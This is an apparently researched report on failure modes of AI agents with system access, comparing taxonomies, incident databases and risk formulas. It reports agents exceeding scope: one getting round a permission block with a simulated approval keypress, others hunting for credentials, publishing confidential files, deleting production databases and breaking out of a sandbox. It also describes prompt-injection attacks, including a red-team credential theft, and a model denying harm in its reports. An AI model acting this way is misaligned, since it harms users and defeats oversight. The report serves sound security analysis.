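# Which failures dominate when AI agents have real system access

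## What a deployed agent can do, and five ways it can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a command shell, a browser, an email account or a database, and acting on the results. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* distinguishes agents from chatbots by their self-direction, meaning that the model works out for itself how to achieve what the user wants, whereas ordinary automation follows a fixed script. Companies now let agents run commands on engineers' machines, move files between services and change production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it works for.

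For example, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, can file the receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, pulls out the vendor and the amount, picks an expense category and submits the claim through the company's own system. Suppose the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it may ask the user whether to open the expense policy on the shared drive. If the user agrees, it reads the policy, revises its plan and submits again. Agents are useful because they can take steps like these that nobody planned, but this also makes their mistakes hard to list in advance.

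### How an agent acts

A deployed agent runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's message. The model then returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call, and it can run to hundreds of calls before then.

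The model acts on the computer only by emitting requests that the harness executes, so a person or another program could always refuse a request before it runs. Tool output is added to the same text as the instructions. Codex labels each item in the prompt with a role that signals how much weight it should carry, but the labels can't enforce that weighting. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, a language model processes the operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved document as one stream of tokens (word fragments), and no method reliably marks some of them as commands and the rest as data.

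A tool call works because it carries a credential (a password, key or access token) that the receiving service accepts. The service checks the credential but not who originated the request. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of a coding assistant that holds a powerful token for GitHub, the code-hosting site. During a handoff, the token leaks to a second agent with a more limited job, and an attacker who can send requests to that agent can then make a private repository public or delete it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a more cautious arrangement for Cowork. The user's main credentials stay in the computer's keychain, and the agent's working environment receives a token that has narrower permissions, lasts for one session and can be revoked separately by the company.

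Developers restrain agents in two main ways. One is an approval prompt, which pauses the agent before a risky call and asks the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this by default before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most requests may deserve approval, but Anthropic also describes users paying less attention as the prompts accumulate.

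A sandbox limits which files and network addresses the agent's processes can reach. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces these limits without anyone's attention. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files, but it confines writing to the project's workspace and denies network access by default. Anthropic found that it cut approval prompts by 84%. Codex's sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, as Bolin notes. Tools that users attach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside services to models, have to supply their own guardrails. A tightly sandboxed agent can therefore still have unguarded access to somebody's mailbox through one of these tools.

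### Why anyone ranks threats

Both safeguards have drawbacks. Prompts take up attention. A sandbox needs new configuration for each added capability, and a task that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Deciding which dangers justify these drawbacks requires a threat model, which is a statement of what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, and what must be protected. For the expenses agent, the team might want to protect the company's money and the employee's card details. The causes of harm might include a doctored receipt with hidden instructions, a dishonest employee, or a model that misreads a decimal point. Scanning incoming documents for hidden instructions wouldn't prevent the decimal error, so a team with only one engineer to spare has to choose which problem to work on.

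The choice is hard because ranking failures by frequency can give a different order from ranking them by worst case. Anthropic separates how likely a failure is from how much damage it could do, and reports that better models and safeguards have reduced the likelihood while wider access has increased the potential damage.

Even within one company, people categorise the risks differently. Anthropic engineers writing about Claude Code list four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake about how far the effects reach, it has been hijacked by instructions an attacker planted, or it pursues a goal of its own, which they do not currently see in practice. Their colleagues writing about containment divide the risks into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. The first list omits malicious or careless users, and the second combines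 overeagerness and honest mistakes. Both lists sort risks by who or what is at fault, so neither has a category for data that ends up in the wrong place or small errors that accumulate.

### The five failures

Five failures recur in arguments about agents with real access, and each needs a definition tight enough to count by.

Exceeding scope means acting beyond what the principal authorised, whether or not the system allowed it. One type is the overeager action, in which the agent takes initiative to help but does something the user would not approve. For example, it might use a credential it happened to find or delete something that blocked the task.

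Misuse within granted permissions is the harmful use of access that the system technically allowed and the instruction covered. The user may intend the harm, or may tell the agent to run a destructive command without understanding what it does.

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads to redirect it to the attacker's goal. In Anthropic's example, an agent is searching a user's inbox, and one email contains an instruction to forward the last ten messages to an outside address.

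Data exfiltration here means the movement of data to a place or person not entitled to it, whatever the cause. It includes accidental leaks, although the word suggests theft in everyday security talk.

A compounding error is a small mistake that later steps or other agents build on until the result is harmful. Sotiropoulos describes a security system in which one agent misreads harmless network traffic as a coordinated attack. Downstream defence agents accept the alert and follow their automated playbooks, isolating networks and shutting down services, so the organisation causes its own outage.

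### Permission and scope

Telling misuse from exceeding scope depends on the difference between permission and scope. Permission is what the surrounding system technically lets the agent do with its credentials and tools. Scope is what the principal has authorised for this task, and it is usually narrower. An action can fall inside or outside each, which gives four cases.

| | The principal authorised it | The principal did not authorise it |
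|---|---|---|
| **The system permits it** | Ordinary work; where it does harm, misuse within granted permissions | Exceeding scope |
| **The system does not permit it** | Blocked work | Exceeding scope by breaking a barrier |

Anthropic's example for the top right cell is adapted from its internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match them and issued a command to delete them. Its credentials permitted the deletion, but the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine.

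The behavior in the bottom right cell takes more ingenuity. Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with only a limited group of outside users in April 2026. The model's system card (the safety report that accompanies it) describes an episode with an earlier version. After a block stopped the model from launching a second agent with permission checks switched off, it launched one with ordinary settings, then wrote a script that simulated the keypress approving the new agent's command. Anthropic's monitoring found that in less than 0.01% of the model's responses, an agent started another with looser permissions than the user probably intended.

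Blocked work, at the bottom left, can lead to the failure next to it, in which the agent tries to get round its restrictions. Anthropic found that such attempts were most common when the model lacked the access its task required, or when an outage or a bug blocked it. When it had no credentials for GitHub or the messaging service Slack, for example, the model sometimes looked for some. Overly tight permissions are therefore arguably a safety problem, as well as slowing the work.

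The lines in the table are less clear than they look. Whether an action is out of scope, for example, depends on how strictly the user's request is read. Anthropic adopted a strict reading for auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a classifier, rather than the user, approves or blocks each risky action. Under that reading, whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. A few customary steps are exempt, such as installing software packages that the project already lists. On a more generous reading, anyone who asks for a result also authorises the usual means of getting it. The deleted branches would then belong one cell to the left, as a harmful use of authority that the user did grant. The event itself doesn't show which reading is right, so two people counting scope violations in the same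 logs could, in good faith, reach quite different totals.

Permission can also be borderline. Suppose an agent hits a login error, searches the configuration files for another token, and finds one that works. The service will accept the request, but nobody issued that token for this task, and the login error was the barrier, so the case belongs at the bottom right.

Applying the table to a whole sequence of steps can also give a different result from applying it to each step alone. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that individually permitted operations can add up to a course of action that is not permitted. For example, an agent may be allowed to read the customer file and to send email, but not to email the customer file to a stranger. A check that examines one call at a time can miss this violation.

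### Five labels on different scales

Ranking the five failures by size makes little sense because they are different kinds of things. Prompt injection is a cause, while data exfiltration is an outcome. Exceeding scope and misuse within granted permissions describe how an action relates to the authority behind it. Compounding is a process by which a small fault becomes a large one. The same incident can therefore fall under more than one heading, as when a prompt injection causes an agent to exfiltrate data.

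Baek and colleagues, who reviewed 66 studies of agent security, designed their classification around the same difficulty. For each threat, they separately record the boundary where it enters, the part of the system it affects, the security property it violates and the kind of agent architecture in which researchers have tested it. Each of these can take several values at once. An injected instruction might enter between agent and tool, affect the agent's reasoning and lead to a breach of authorisation. But the scheme leaves out the order of events, which is essential to describing how failures compound. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that reports of agent security incidents should describe the agent's whole trajectory, because these incidents unfold over a series of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses, whereas an incident with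 a simpler AI system may involve only one input and one output.

A single event can easily fit three of the labels. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, running an authorised test attack on the company, tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine set-up work. Partway through, the prompt told the agent to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent completed the theft 24 times. The outcome was exfiltration. The company calls the cause direct prompt injection because an attacker wrote the instructions, although the user entered them. The relation to authority was misuse within granted permissions, because the system allowed every step and the user had issued the instruction.

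In another case from the same source, an outsider showed that a malicious file in a user's Cowork folder could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's service, which the sandbox had to let the agent reach. Here too, an attacker's text caused a leak through a permitted channel. But this user hadn't asked for the upload, so the agent exceeded its scope.

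### A script on a public page

Both of those cases involve an attacker. A harder case, with no attacker, comes from the incident log, again as adapted by Anthropic. An agent trying to share a script for debugging wrote a command to post it as a GitHub Gist, a page on GitHub's code-sharing service. Auto mode is designed to block this as data exfiltration because the user may consider the contents confidential.

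Nobody had planted an instruction, so this was not prompt injection. The system permitted the command because the agent had a shell and a GitHub login. The user had wanted the script debugged and had said nothing about publishing it, so publishing it was an overeager action that exceeded the scope of the task. It was also exfiltration, because people with no right to the script could read it once the page was up. A security team that watches only for attackers would record nothing. A team that monitors outgoing traffic would record a leak, and one that reads agents' transcripts would record an overeager action. The last two teams would both be right, but pooling their counts would count the same incident twice.

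The same command would be classified differently if the facts around it changed. If the user had asked the agent to put the script on a Gist for a contractor, and neither had noticed that it contained a password, the event would be misuse within granted permissions. If a comment in a downloaded file had told the agent to post the script, the event would also count as prompt injection. If the company had blocked Gist and the agent had found another site, it would have broken a barrier. If the script was a harmless snippet that the user would gladly have shared, there would be no exfiltration and perhaps no failure worth recording.

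Anthropic's monitoring found this sort of leak in both the final and earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The model shared confidential material with colleagues inside the company through services that create externally visible web pages. There was no sign of malicious intent in the transcripts. It happened in fewer than two in a million completions, and Anthropic then added classifiers and network controls against it. A long task can run to hundreds of completions, so the rate per task will be higher.

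### Where the OWASP list fits

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit whose lists of common software weaknesses many security teams use as checklists. In December 2025 it published a Top 10 for agents, which it credits to more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). The categories, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, are Agent Goal Hijack, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, Identity and Privilege Abuse, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, Unexpected Code Execution, Memory and Context Poisoning, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, Cascading Failures, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, and Rogue Agents. The five failures in this section match these categories only roughly.

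| Failure | Kind of label | Closest OWASP categories |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding scope | Relation to authority | Split among Tool Misuse (ASI02), Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) and Rogue Agents (ASI10) |
| Misuse within granted permissions | Relation to authority | Tool Misuse (ASI02) |
| Prompt injection | Cause | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), and a route into several others |
| Data exfiltration | Outcome | None of its own; a possible result of ASI01, ASI02 and ASI04, among others |
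| Compounding errors | Process | Cascading Failures (ASI08) |

Prompt injection has the most obvious counterpart among OWASP's ten categories and also maps to the most of them; Help Net Security reports that OWASP connects it to six. Tool Misuse is a looser fit. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) sorted several hundred public disclosures by these categories in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They assign the Tool Misuse code when an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within its granted privileges. Their definition considers permission but not scope, so it would cover both the script on the public page and a destructive command that the user had expressly ordered. For Cascading Failures, they require a fault to spread beyond its origin, across agents, sessions or workflows, so an early mistake that spoils the rest of one long task doesn't fit well. Of the 451 records they judged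 to be within OWASP's scope, 350 carried more than one code.

In the best-known case of an overeager agent, a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a live production database in July 2025, during a code freeze and after repeated instructions to change nothing. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) has no separate category for overeager agents and lists the incident under Rogue Agents, alongside misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Under the definitions above, the agent exceeded its scope, and the incident belongs in the cell where the system permits what the principal has forbidden. No attacker was involved, but an attacker using prompt injection would have exploited the same permissions, according to a later OWASP document reported by Help Net Security.

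## What "dominates" means, and what incident databases can rank

A failure can dominate in at least four senses. It may be the one most often reported in databases, security advisories and news stories. It may have the highest rate per session, where a session is one use of an agent. It may cause the worst single loss, which matters most to a company that could not survive one disaster. Or it may have the largest expected loss, which is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. A company dividing up a fixed security budget has most reason to use expected loss, but reports are much easier to count.

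The four meanings of "dominates" can give different answers within one company. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's agents run a million sessions a month. In 100 of them the agent causes an accident, which here means harm with no attacker involved, at an average cost of $1,000. In another 500, the agent reads instructions planted by an attacker, and five of these injection attacks succeed, at $50,000 each. Accidents are twenty times as frequent as successful injections, but injections cost $250,000 a month and accidents cost $100,000. If one deleted database accounts for $80,000 of the accident total, the worst single loss is also an accident. If the company doesn't disclose its accidents while outside researchers publish thirty demonstrations of injection against its product, injection has the most reports.

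### When injection overtakes accidents

A short formula gives the point at which the ranking by expected loss flips. Let r be the share of sessions in which an accident occurs and L1 its average cost. Accidents then cost r × L1 per session on average. An injection has to clear two hurdles. The attacker's text must reach the session, which happens in a share a of sessions, and it must then work, with probability s. That probability is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If a successful attack costs L2 on average, injection costs a × s × L2 per session. It overtakes accidents when

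a > (r × L1) / (s × L2).

For the invented company, the threshold is 0.02% of sessions. Attacks reach 0.05%, so injection is ahead.

The attack success rate has a large effect on the result. Assume that accidents occur in one in 10,000 sessions, and that an accident does as much harm as a successful attack.

| Attack success rate (s) | Injection overtakes accidents when attacks reach more than |
|---|---|
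| 0.1% | 10% of sessions (1 in 10) |
| 6% | 0.17% of sessions (1 in 600) |
| 60% | 0.017% of sessions (1 in 6,000) |

Two engineers can therefore agree about every accident on record and still rank the threats differently if one thinks nearly all injections fail and the other thinks more than half succeed. The ranking depends just as much on the size of the losses. If a theft causes ten times the loss of an average accident, every threshold in the table falls to a tenth of its value.

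The share of sessions that attacks reach also varies with the job. An agent that answers mail from strangers reads far more hostile text than one that works on a private code repository, so even with the same model, injection could dominate for the first and accidents for the second. Attackers also choose their targets, and more of them will try if success becomes more likely or more lucrative. A value of a measured in a quiet year would then be too low. The average losses are hard to estimate because one catastrophic deletion can change L1 more than hundreds of lost files can.

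Every term in the formula is either a cost or a rate. The denominator of each rate is the number of sessions in which the failure could have occurred. Incident databases are the obvious public place to look for these numbers.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues published in September 2026, helps with this comparison because it separates actual harm from harm that someone showed to be possible. They searched 17 kinds of source, including existing incident databases, vulnerability advisories, vendors' disclosures, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026.

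The registry includes an event only if the curators could retrieve at least one source and quote a passage from it, word for word, that establishes what happened. Another 52 leads failed this test and are not in any of the counts. The quotation proves only that a source made the claim, and Kumar and colleagues did not reproduce the events. They left out jailbreaks that only produce text, deepfakes, audits of biased outputs and disputes over training data.

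Two labels on each record matter most here. The first is realised harm, which requires that a real party suffered a real consequence. The Replit deletion meets this requirement, but EchoLeak, an email attack that researchers showed could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, does not, because nobody documented a customer who lost anything. The second label is how the event became public. "In the wild" covers attacks and attempted attacks that someone observed, and "safety failure" covers events with no adversary. The other categories are responsible disclosure, in which a finder reports a flaw so that the vendor can fix it, and research demonstrations. One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person who could see those labels checked all 487 records, so nobody measured how often two people working separately would have agreed.

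The table gives realised harm by route, first for the whole catalogue and then for the 336 records in which a generative system was involved and the agent itself took the action. The right-hand column sums figures that Kumar and colleagues break down by level of autonomy.

| Route to disclosure | Realised harm, all records | Realised harm, generative agent acted |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 92 of 110 | 44 of 56 |
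| No adversary | 87 of 92 | 34 of 38 |
| Responsible disclosure | 2 of 199 | 2 of 164 |
| Research demonstration | 3 of 86 | 1 of 78 |
| Total | 184 of 487 | 81 of 336 |

Disclosures and demonstrations make up 59% of the catalogue and contain five cases of realised harm, so ranking failures by number of records mostly reflects what researchers chose to look for. The 2 in 199 figure doesn't show that the disclosed flaws were harmless, because researchers who follow the rules report a flaw before anyone gets hurt. If criminals exploit it later, that campaign can get a separate record under "in the wild".

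### Forty-four attacks and thirty-four accidents

The full catalogue contains nearly equal numbers of attacks and accidents with realised harm, at 92 and 87. Many of these cases have little to do with agents calling tools. The catalogue includes 44 records of robots and vehicles that run on non-generative software, and 43 of them involved realised harm. Comparing the subset totals shows that all 44 are in the no-adversary class, so these machines account for about half of the 87 accidents. In another ten accidents, the AI system did not take the harmful action itself. The same is true of 48 of the 92 attacks, typically because the AI was the target or because a person acted on its output.

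That leaves 81 cases in which a generative agent did real damage: 44 attacks in the wild, 34 accidents and three from the other two routes. In one of these three, Copilot returned cached contents of private code repositories, including working secrets. In another, someone used an exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of a software package. In the third, a research demonstration ran attacker-controlled code on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

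The registry records 44 attacks and 34 accidents, but its list of triggers includes malicious components, conventional software vulnerabilities and deliberate misuse as well as prompt injection. If just eleven of the attacks began with something other than an injected instruction, accidents would outnumber injections. The accidents are also hard to divide among the other failures. The registry has a field for the agent's tool access, but it is marked "unknown" in all 487 records, and the sources seldom establish what authority the agent had, whether the damage was reversible or how much money it cost. Readers therefore usually can't tell whether an agent exceeded its scope or misused permissions it had been granted, and they can't compare losses.

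Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry for any kind of ranking. They state that none of its counts estimates how often failures happen, how risky a vendor is or whether a safeguard works, and they rule out using it for ranking vendors. Their own checks show that the share of records with realised harm depends heavily on which sources are included. A single security research site supplies 75 of the 336 records in the right-hand column, none with realised harm. Leaving that site out raises the share from 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

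The registry's raw figures overstate the link between autonomy and harm, because records about different levels of autonomy reached it by different routes. Realised harm appears in 8% of records about assistants and 54% of records about fully autonomous agents, but disclosures and demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 assistant records and only 26 of the 59 fully autonomous ones. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue to give each level of autonomy the same mix of routes, the figures became 42% and 45%.

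Two further problems affect any count drawn from the registry. The registry gives one record to a malware campaign with thousands of victims and one to a single user's lost folder. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest they consider relevant to both collection and coding. They plan a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not running when they froze the data.

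### Counts that leave attackers out

The data-security company Cyera gave a much-simplified answer to the ranking question in May 2026, in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). Halamish and Tokarev began with 7,246 public reports from the AI Incident Database, trackers run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and community forums. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the reports, reviewed the results by hand, and verified 344 as relevant to companies. In 188 of these, an autonomous system did harm in production with no attacker involved.

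The 188 incidents can't show that accidents outnumber attacks, because incidents were counted only if they had no attacker. A comparison would need a count of attacks made under the same rules, which Halamish and Tokarev don't give. The other 156 verified cases might have supplied one, but Halamish and Tokarev don't say how many of those involved an attacker. They also define the 344 verified cases as incidents relevant to companies in one version of the report and as cases of agent-inflicted damage in another.

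The breakdown also has arithmetic problems. Its three categories are access-control failures (59), exposure of data and secrets (22) and real-world damage (137), which add up to 218, thirty more than the total. Some incidents may belong to two categories, but the report doesn't mention overlap. Within the real-world damage category, the text doesn't match the chart.

| Type of real-world damage | Text | Chart |
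|---|---|---|
| Deletion and code destruction | 65 | 69 |
| Service disruption | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| Total | 137 | 138 |

The number of data incidents is 22 in one passage and 18 in another. The two versions also conflict on the worst single loss. In the shorter one, the most expensive incidents came from software following someone's instructions, while in the longer one, Halamish and Tokarev write that malicious actors caused the most harmful results. One of these is presumably an editing slip.

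One of Cyera's findings still holds. Deletion is the largest type of damage by a factor of two on either set of figures, and the cases overwhelmingly involve coding agents that could run destructive commands without a confirmation step. This ranks the outcomes of publicly known accidents, so it helps a company decide which accident to prevent first, but not whether to prioritize preventing accidents or attacks.

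METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, keeps a list with a similar restriction, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, two came anonymously from companies, and 24 come from public documents. Of the public cases, 21 appear in Anthropic's system cards and three in a post by OpenAI. Anthropic's count is more likely high because it publishes more about its agents than because they behave worse, so the list isn't a reliable ranking of developers. METR adds that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

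### A newer count with accidents far ahead

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, late November 2026) counts both attacks and accidents, and its result is very different from the registry's. It covers 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, collected mainly to rebuild them as experiments. AI agents did most of the collecting and checked each report against the most detailed source they could open. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually in a number, a date or a model's name. Two conflicted with their sources. One of these said an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error. The remaining seven stayed unconfirmed.

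Of the verified incidents, 199 met the study's conditions, and 109 of those involved attackers. Attacks therefore make up most of the reports, but they are outnumbered by other incidents when only those that caused harm are counted.

| Kind of evidence | Incidents | Attacker involved | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the wild | 72 | 10 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstrations on shipped products | 89 | 88 | 76 |

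Twenty-eight of the remaining incidents came from vendors' evaluations and ten from threat reports about attack campaigns.

Among generative agents that did real harm, the registry has 44 attacks and 34 accidents, while this study has 10 attacks and 62 accidents. The admission rules probably explain much of the gap. Wang, Alam and colleagues exclude incidents in which the agent's owner was malicious, and they require that an action the agent chose caused the harm. The registry includes people who use agents to attack others. The period also matters, because the registry starts earlier and closed in early September. The newer study counts 13 accidents in all of 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while attacks rose only from 50 to 59. Moving all ten attack campaigns into the study's harm group would still leave accidents ahead by 62 to 20.

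Labelling errors are unlikely to account for a lead of that size. When another model relabelled the 72 harmful incidents without seeing the first labels, it agreed in 66 cases about whether an attacker was present. Biased reporting is a more serious worry. Injections could have done harm as often as accidents, but only if an accident were about 31 times as likely as an injection to reach the public record. The registry's ranking is far more fragile, because its lead for attackers would vanish if attacks were only 1.3 times as likely as accidents to become public. Even if the newer figures reflect real frequencies, injection would have the larger expected loss if the average injection caused more than 31 times the loss of the average accident. That multiple is very rough, because the sample contains just two injections.

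The study also labels why each agent caused harm, which comes closer to ranking the five failures. The most common cause among the 72 harmful incidents was a wrong target (23), where the agent acted on the wrong environment, file, recipient or amount. The second most common was unchecked authority (21), where the agent did roughly what its user asked but took a high-impact step that a human process would have held for approval. The agent overreached its goal in ten cases and broke an explicit rule in seven.

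The last two groups plainly exceeded scope. Whether the first two did depends on how strictly one reads the request. On a strict reading, as many as 61 of the 72 exceeded scope. On a generous reading, 17 did, and the first two groups count as misuse within granted permissions. The label closest to compounding errors, for a failed recovery that grows into the harm, applies to only two of the 199 incidents. But when a report named several causes, the labellers chose the one closest to the agent's final decision, which tends to hide mistakes made many steps earlier.

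### Twelve failure modes from 695 incidents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026), a taxonomy, takes a third approach and starts from a much larger collection. It combines the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC repository, another public collection of AI incidents and controversies. From 3,754 entries, Wang, Zhu and colleagues selected 979 by agent product, tag or title, then removed 29 duplicates and rejected 255 after reading the sources, which left 695. They also sampled 280 of the entries their search had passed over and found that 23 qualified, so the set of 695 probably misses a couple of hundred.

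They sorted the incidents into 12 failure modes, according to what went wrong between the agent and the people using or encountering it, and an incident can have several. The most common is boundary violation (261 incidents), in which the agent reaches further or does more than the user asked, followed by unclear provenance (224) and failures that go undetected (152).

The number of boundary violations is a poor measure of how often agents exceed their scope, because 170 of the 261 happened at low autonomy, where the user took part in every step. In one, an image tool lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. Low-autonomy incidents make up 65% of the collection, and many involve chatbots with no access to anyone's systems. Boundary violation is also the largest mode among the 242 high-autonomy incidents, with 91. That is 38%, the same share as at low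 autonomy, so the collection gives no sign that more independent agents overstep in a larger share of their reported failures.

None of the 12 modes is defined by whether an attacker was involved. The taxonomy puts a financial firm's agent that someone tricked into exporting 45,000 customer records under "no timely intervention", because nobody had to approve the export. An agent that accidentally deleted a software company's production database is in the same group. The grouping helps a designer decide where to put an approval step, since one might have stopped both failures, but it can't be used to rank injection against accidents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues state that their counts describe the public record, not how common each failure is in use.

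### What the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor leave out

Most of these counts draw on the same general collections, which were designed to cover AI harms of every kind. By September 2026, entry numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1697. Its newest entries then concerned police officers who used licence-plate readers to track women, a medical transcription tool that added false drug use to a patient's record, and sexual deepfakes. The database groups news reports by incident. Its *ai agent systems* page shows 16 reports for a single event, in which an Anthropic research model broke into a real company's application during a test. Counting reports instead of incidents would therefore measure the amount of news coverage.

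Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that neither this database nor the AIAAIC repository records how autonomously an agent was running. Both also lack fields for how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, whether there was an approval step, whether anyone could undo the result, and who bore the loss.

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which groups news stories into incidents and hazards, lets readers filter by the type and level of harm and by autonomy, but not by the agent's permissions, its tools or what triggered the failure. Some entries do not describe an event. For example, OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026) summarises a report that 32% of organisations had suffered breaches through APIs, and according to its labelling note, AI was involved only indirectly.

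An entry about a real agent accident can still lack the detail needed to classify it. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, working from other reports, add that the agent used an access token issued for managing web domains that could also destroy production data. The deletion looks like an honest mistake from the OECD's summary alone, but the token detail makes it look like the agent exceeded its scope, which an overly permissive credential made possible.

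Better-designed forms would only partly help, because the evidence often isn't public. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that reporting to these databases is voluntary and relies on public material. Reports therefore usually leave out the agent's written reasoning and activity logs, which investigators would need to establish, say, how an injected instruction succeeded. The agent's own account is a poor substitute. In the experiments by Wang, Alam and colleagues, one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, omitted or denied the harm in its closing message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

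### Who reports, and out of how many

Some failures are much easier to notice than others. A deleted database stops the business, and its owner may complain in public the same day, while a leaked password may cause no visible trouble. Halamish and Tokarev think that exposed secrets and weak access controls are heavily under-reported, because companies fix them quietly or never find out. A competent thief using prompt injection would also try to stay unnoticed. This suggests that the public record overstates deletions relative to leaks, and perhaps accidents relative to attacks.

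Other pressures favour the reporting of attacks. Security researchers earn credit for publishing a new injection, while an employee whose agent wiped a test server has little reason to tell anyone. The choice of source can also affect which failures appear. Hasan and Biswas, cited by Wang, Alam and colleagues, searched 16,586 issues that users had filed on GitHub about coding tools and found 547 operational safety failures, more than the whole Agent Incident Registry contains. Users file these issues to report what went wrong with their tools, so one would expect to find accidents there.

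There is some independent reason to think injection has done little damage so far. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that there is extensive research on attacking AI systems but few documented attacks on systems in operation. They cite studies in which real attackers preferred phishing, stolen credentials and compromised software suppliers because these are cheaper and more reliable. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, before companies gave agents so much access. Their description of criminals' habits is plausible, but criminals change their habits when a cheaper method appears.

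Companies hold far more evidence than the public does. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays that most of these episodes were not known to have caused real-world harm. The few hundred public incidents are a tiny, non-random sample by comparison.

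Even a complete list of incidents would not give a failure rate, because it would not include the number of sessions agents ran. In Cyera's count, Halamish and Tokarev found 27 accidents from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to companies letting agents act unattended. Without the number of sessions, we can't tell whether each session became more dangerous, companies ran many more sessions at the same risk, or journalists started looking for incidents.

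Mandatory reporting will not soon show which failures dominate. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but Pustozerova and colleagues explain that the duty applies only when an incident causes harm. An injection that gave an attacker control of an agent without causing a listed harm would go unreported. Recent amendments have also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

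Experiments can supply some of the information missing from the counts. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 of their incidents offline, some in more than one version, and gave five current models the same tasks. With the original hazard in place, such as a test suite connected to the live database, the models did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions. In matched versions without the hazard, they did so in at most 1%. The accident rate r is the share of sessions that contain a hazard multiplied by the chance that the agent causes harm when it is present, just as the formula for injection multiplies the share of sessions that attacks reach by the chance that an attack works. The experiments estimate the second factor in r for hazards that had already caused an incident. If one session in 2,000 contained such a hazard and agents caused harm in a fifth of those sessions, r would be the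 0.01% assumed above. But nobody has published how many ordinary sessions have a test suite connected to a live database.

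## Exceeding scope: agents that do more than they were asked

Many of the best-documented scope violations begin when an agent gets stuck. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. Nobody had attacked the agent, and publishing the report would have solved the immediate problem, but the user had not agreed to make it public.

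### From an obstacle to an irreversible act

Agents usually exceed their scope after they meet an obstacle, such as a failed login, a check that rejects their work or a missing file. An agent that gives up at that point does no harm. OpenAI's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a newer model, built to work alone for very long periods, that often kept trying. In one internal trial, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post its results on GitHub.

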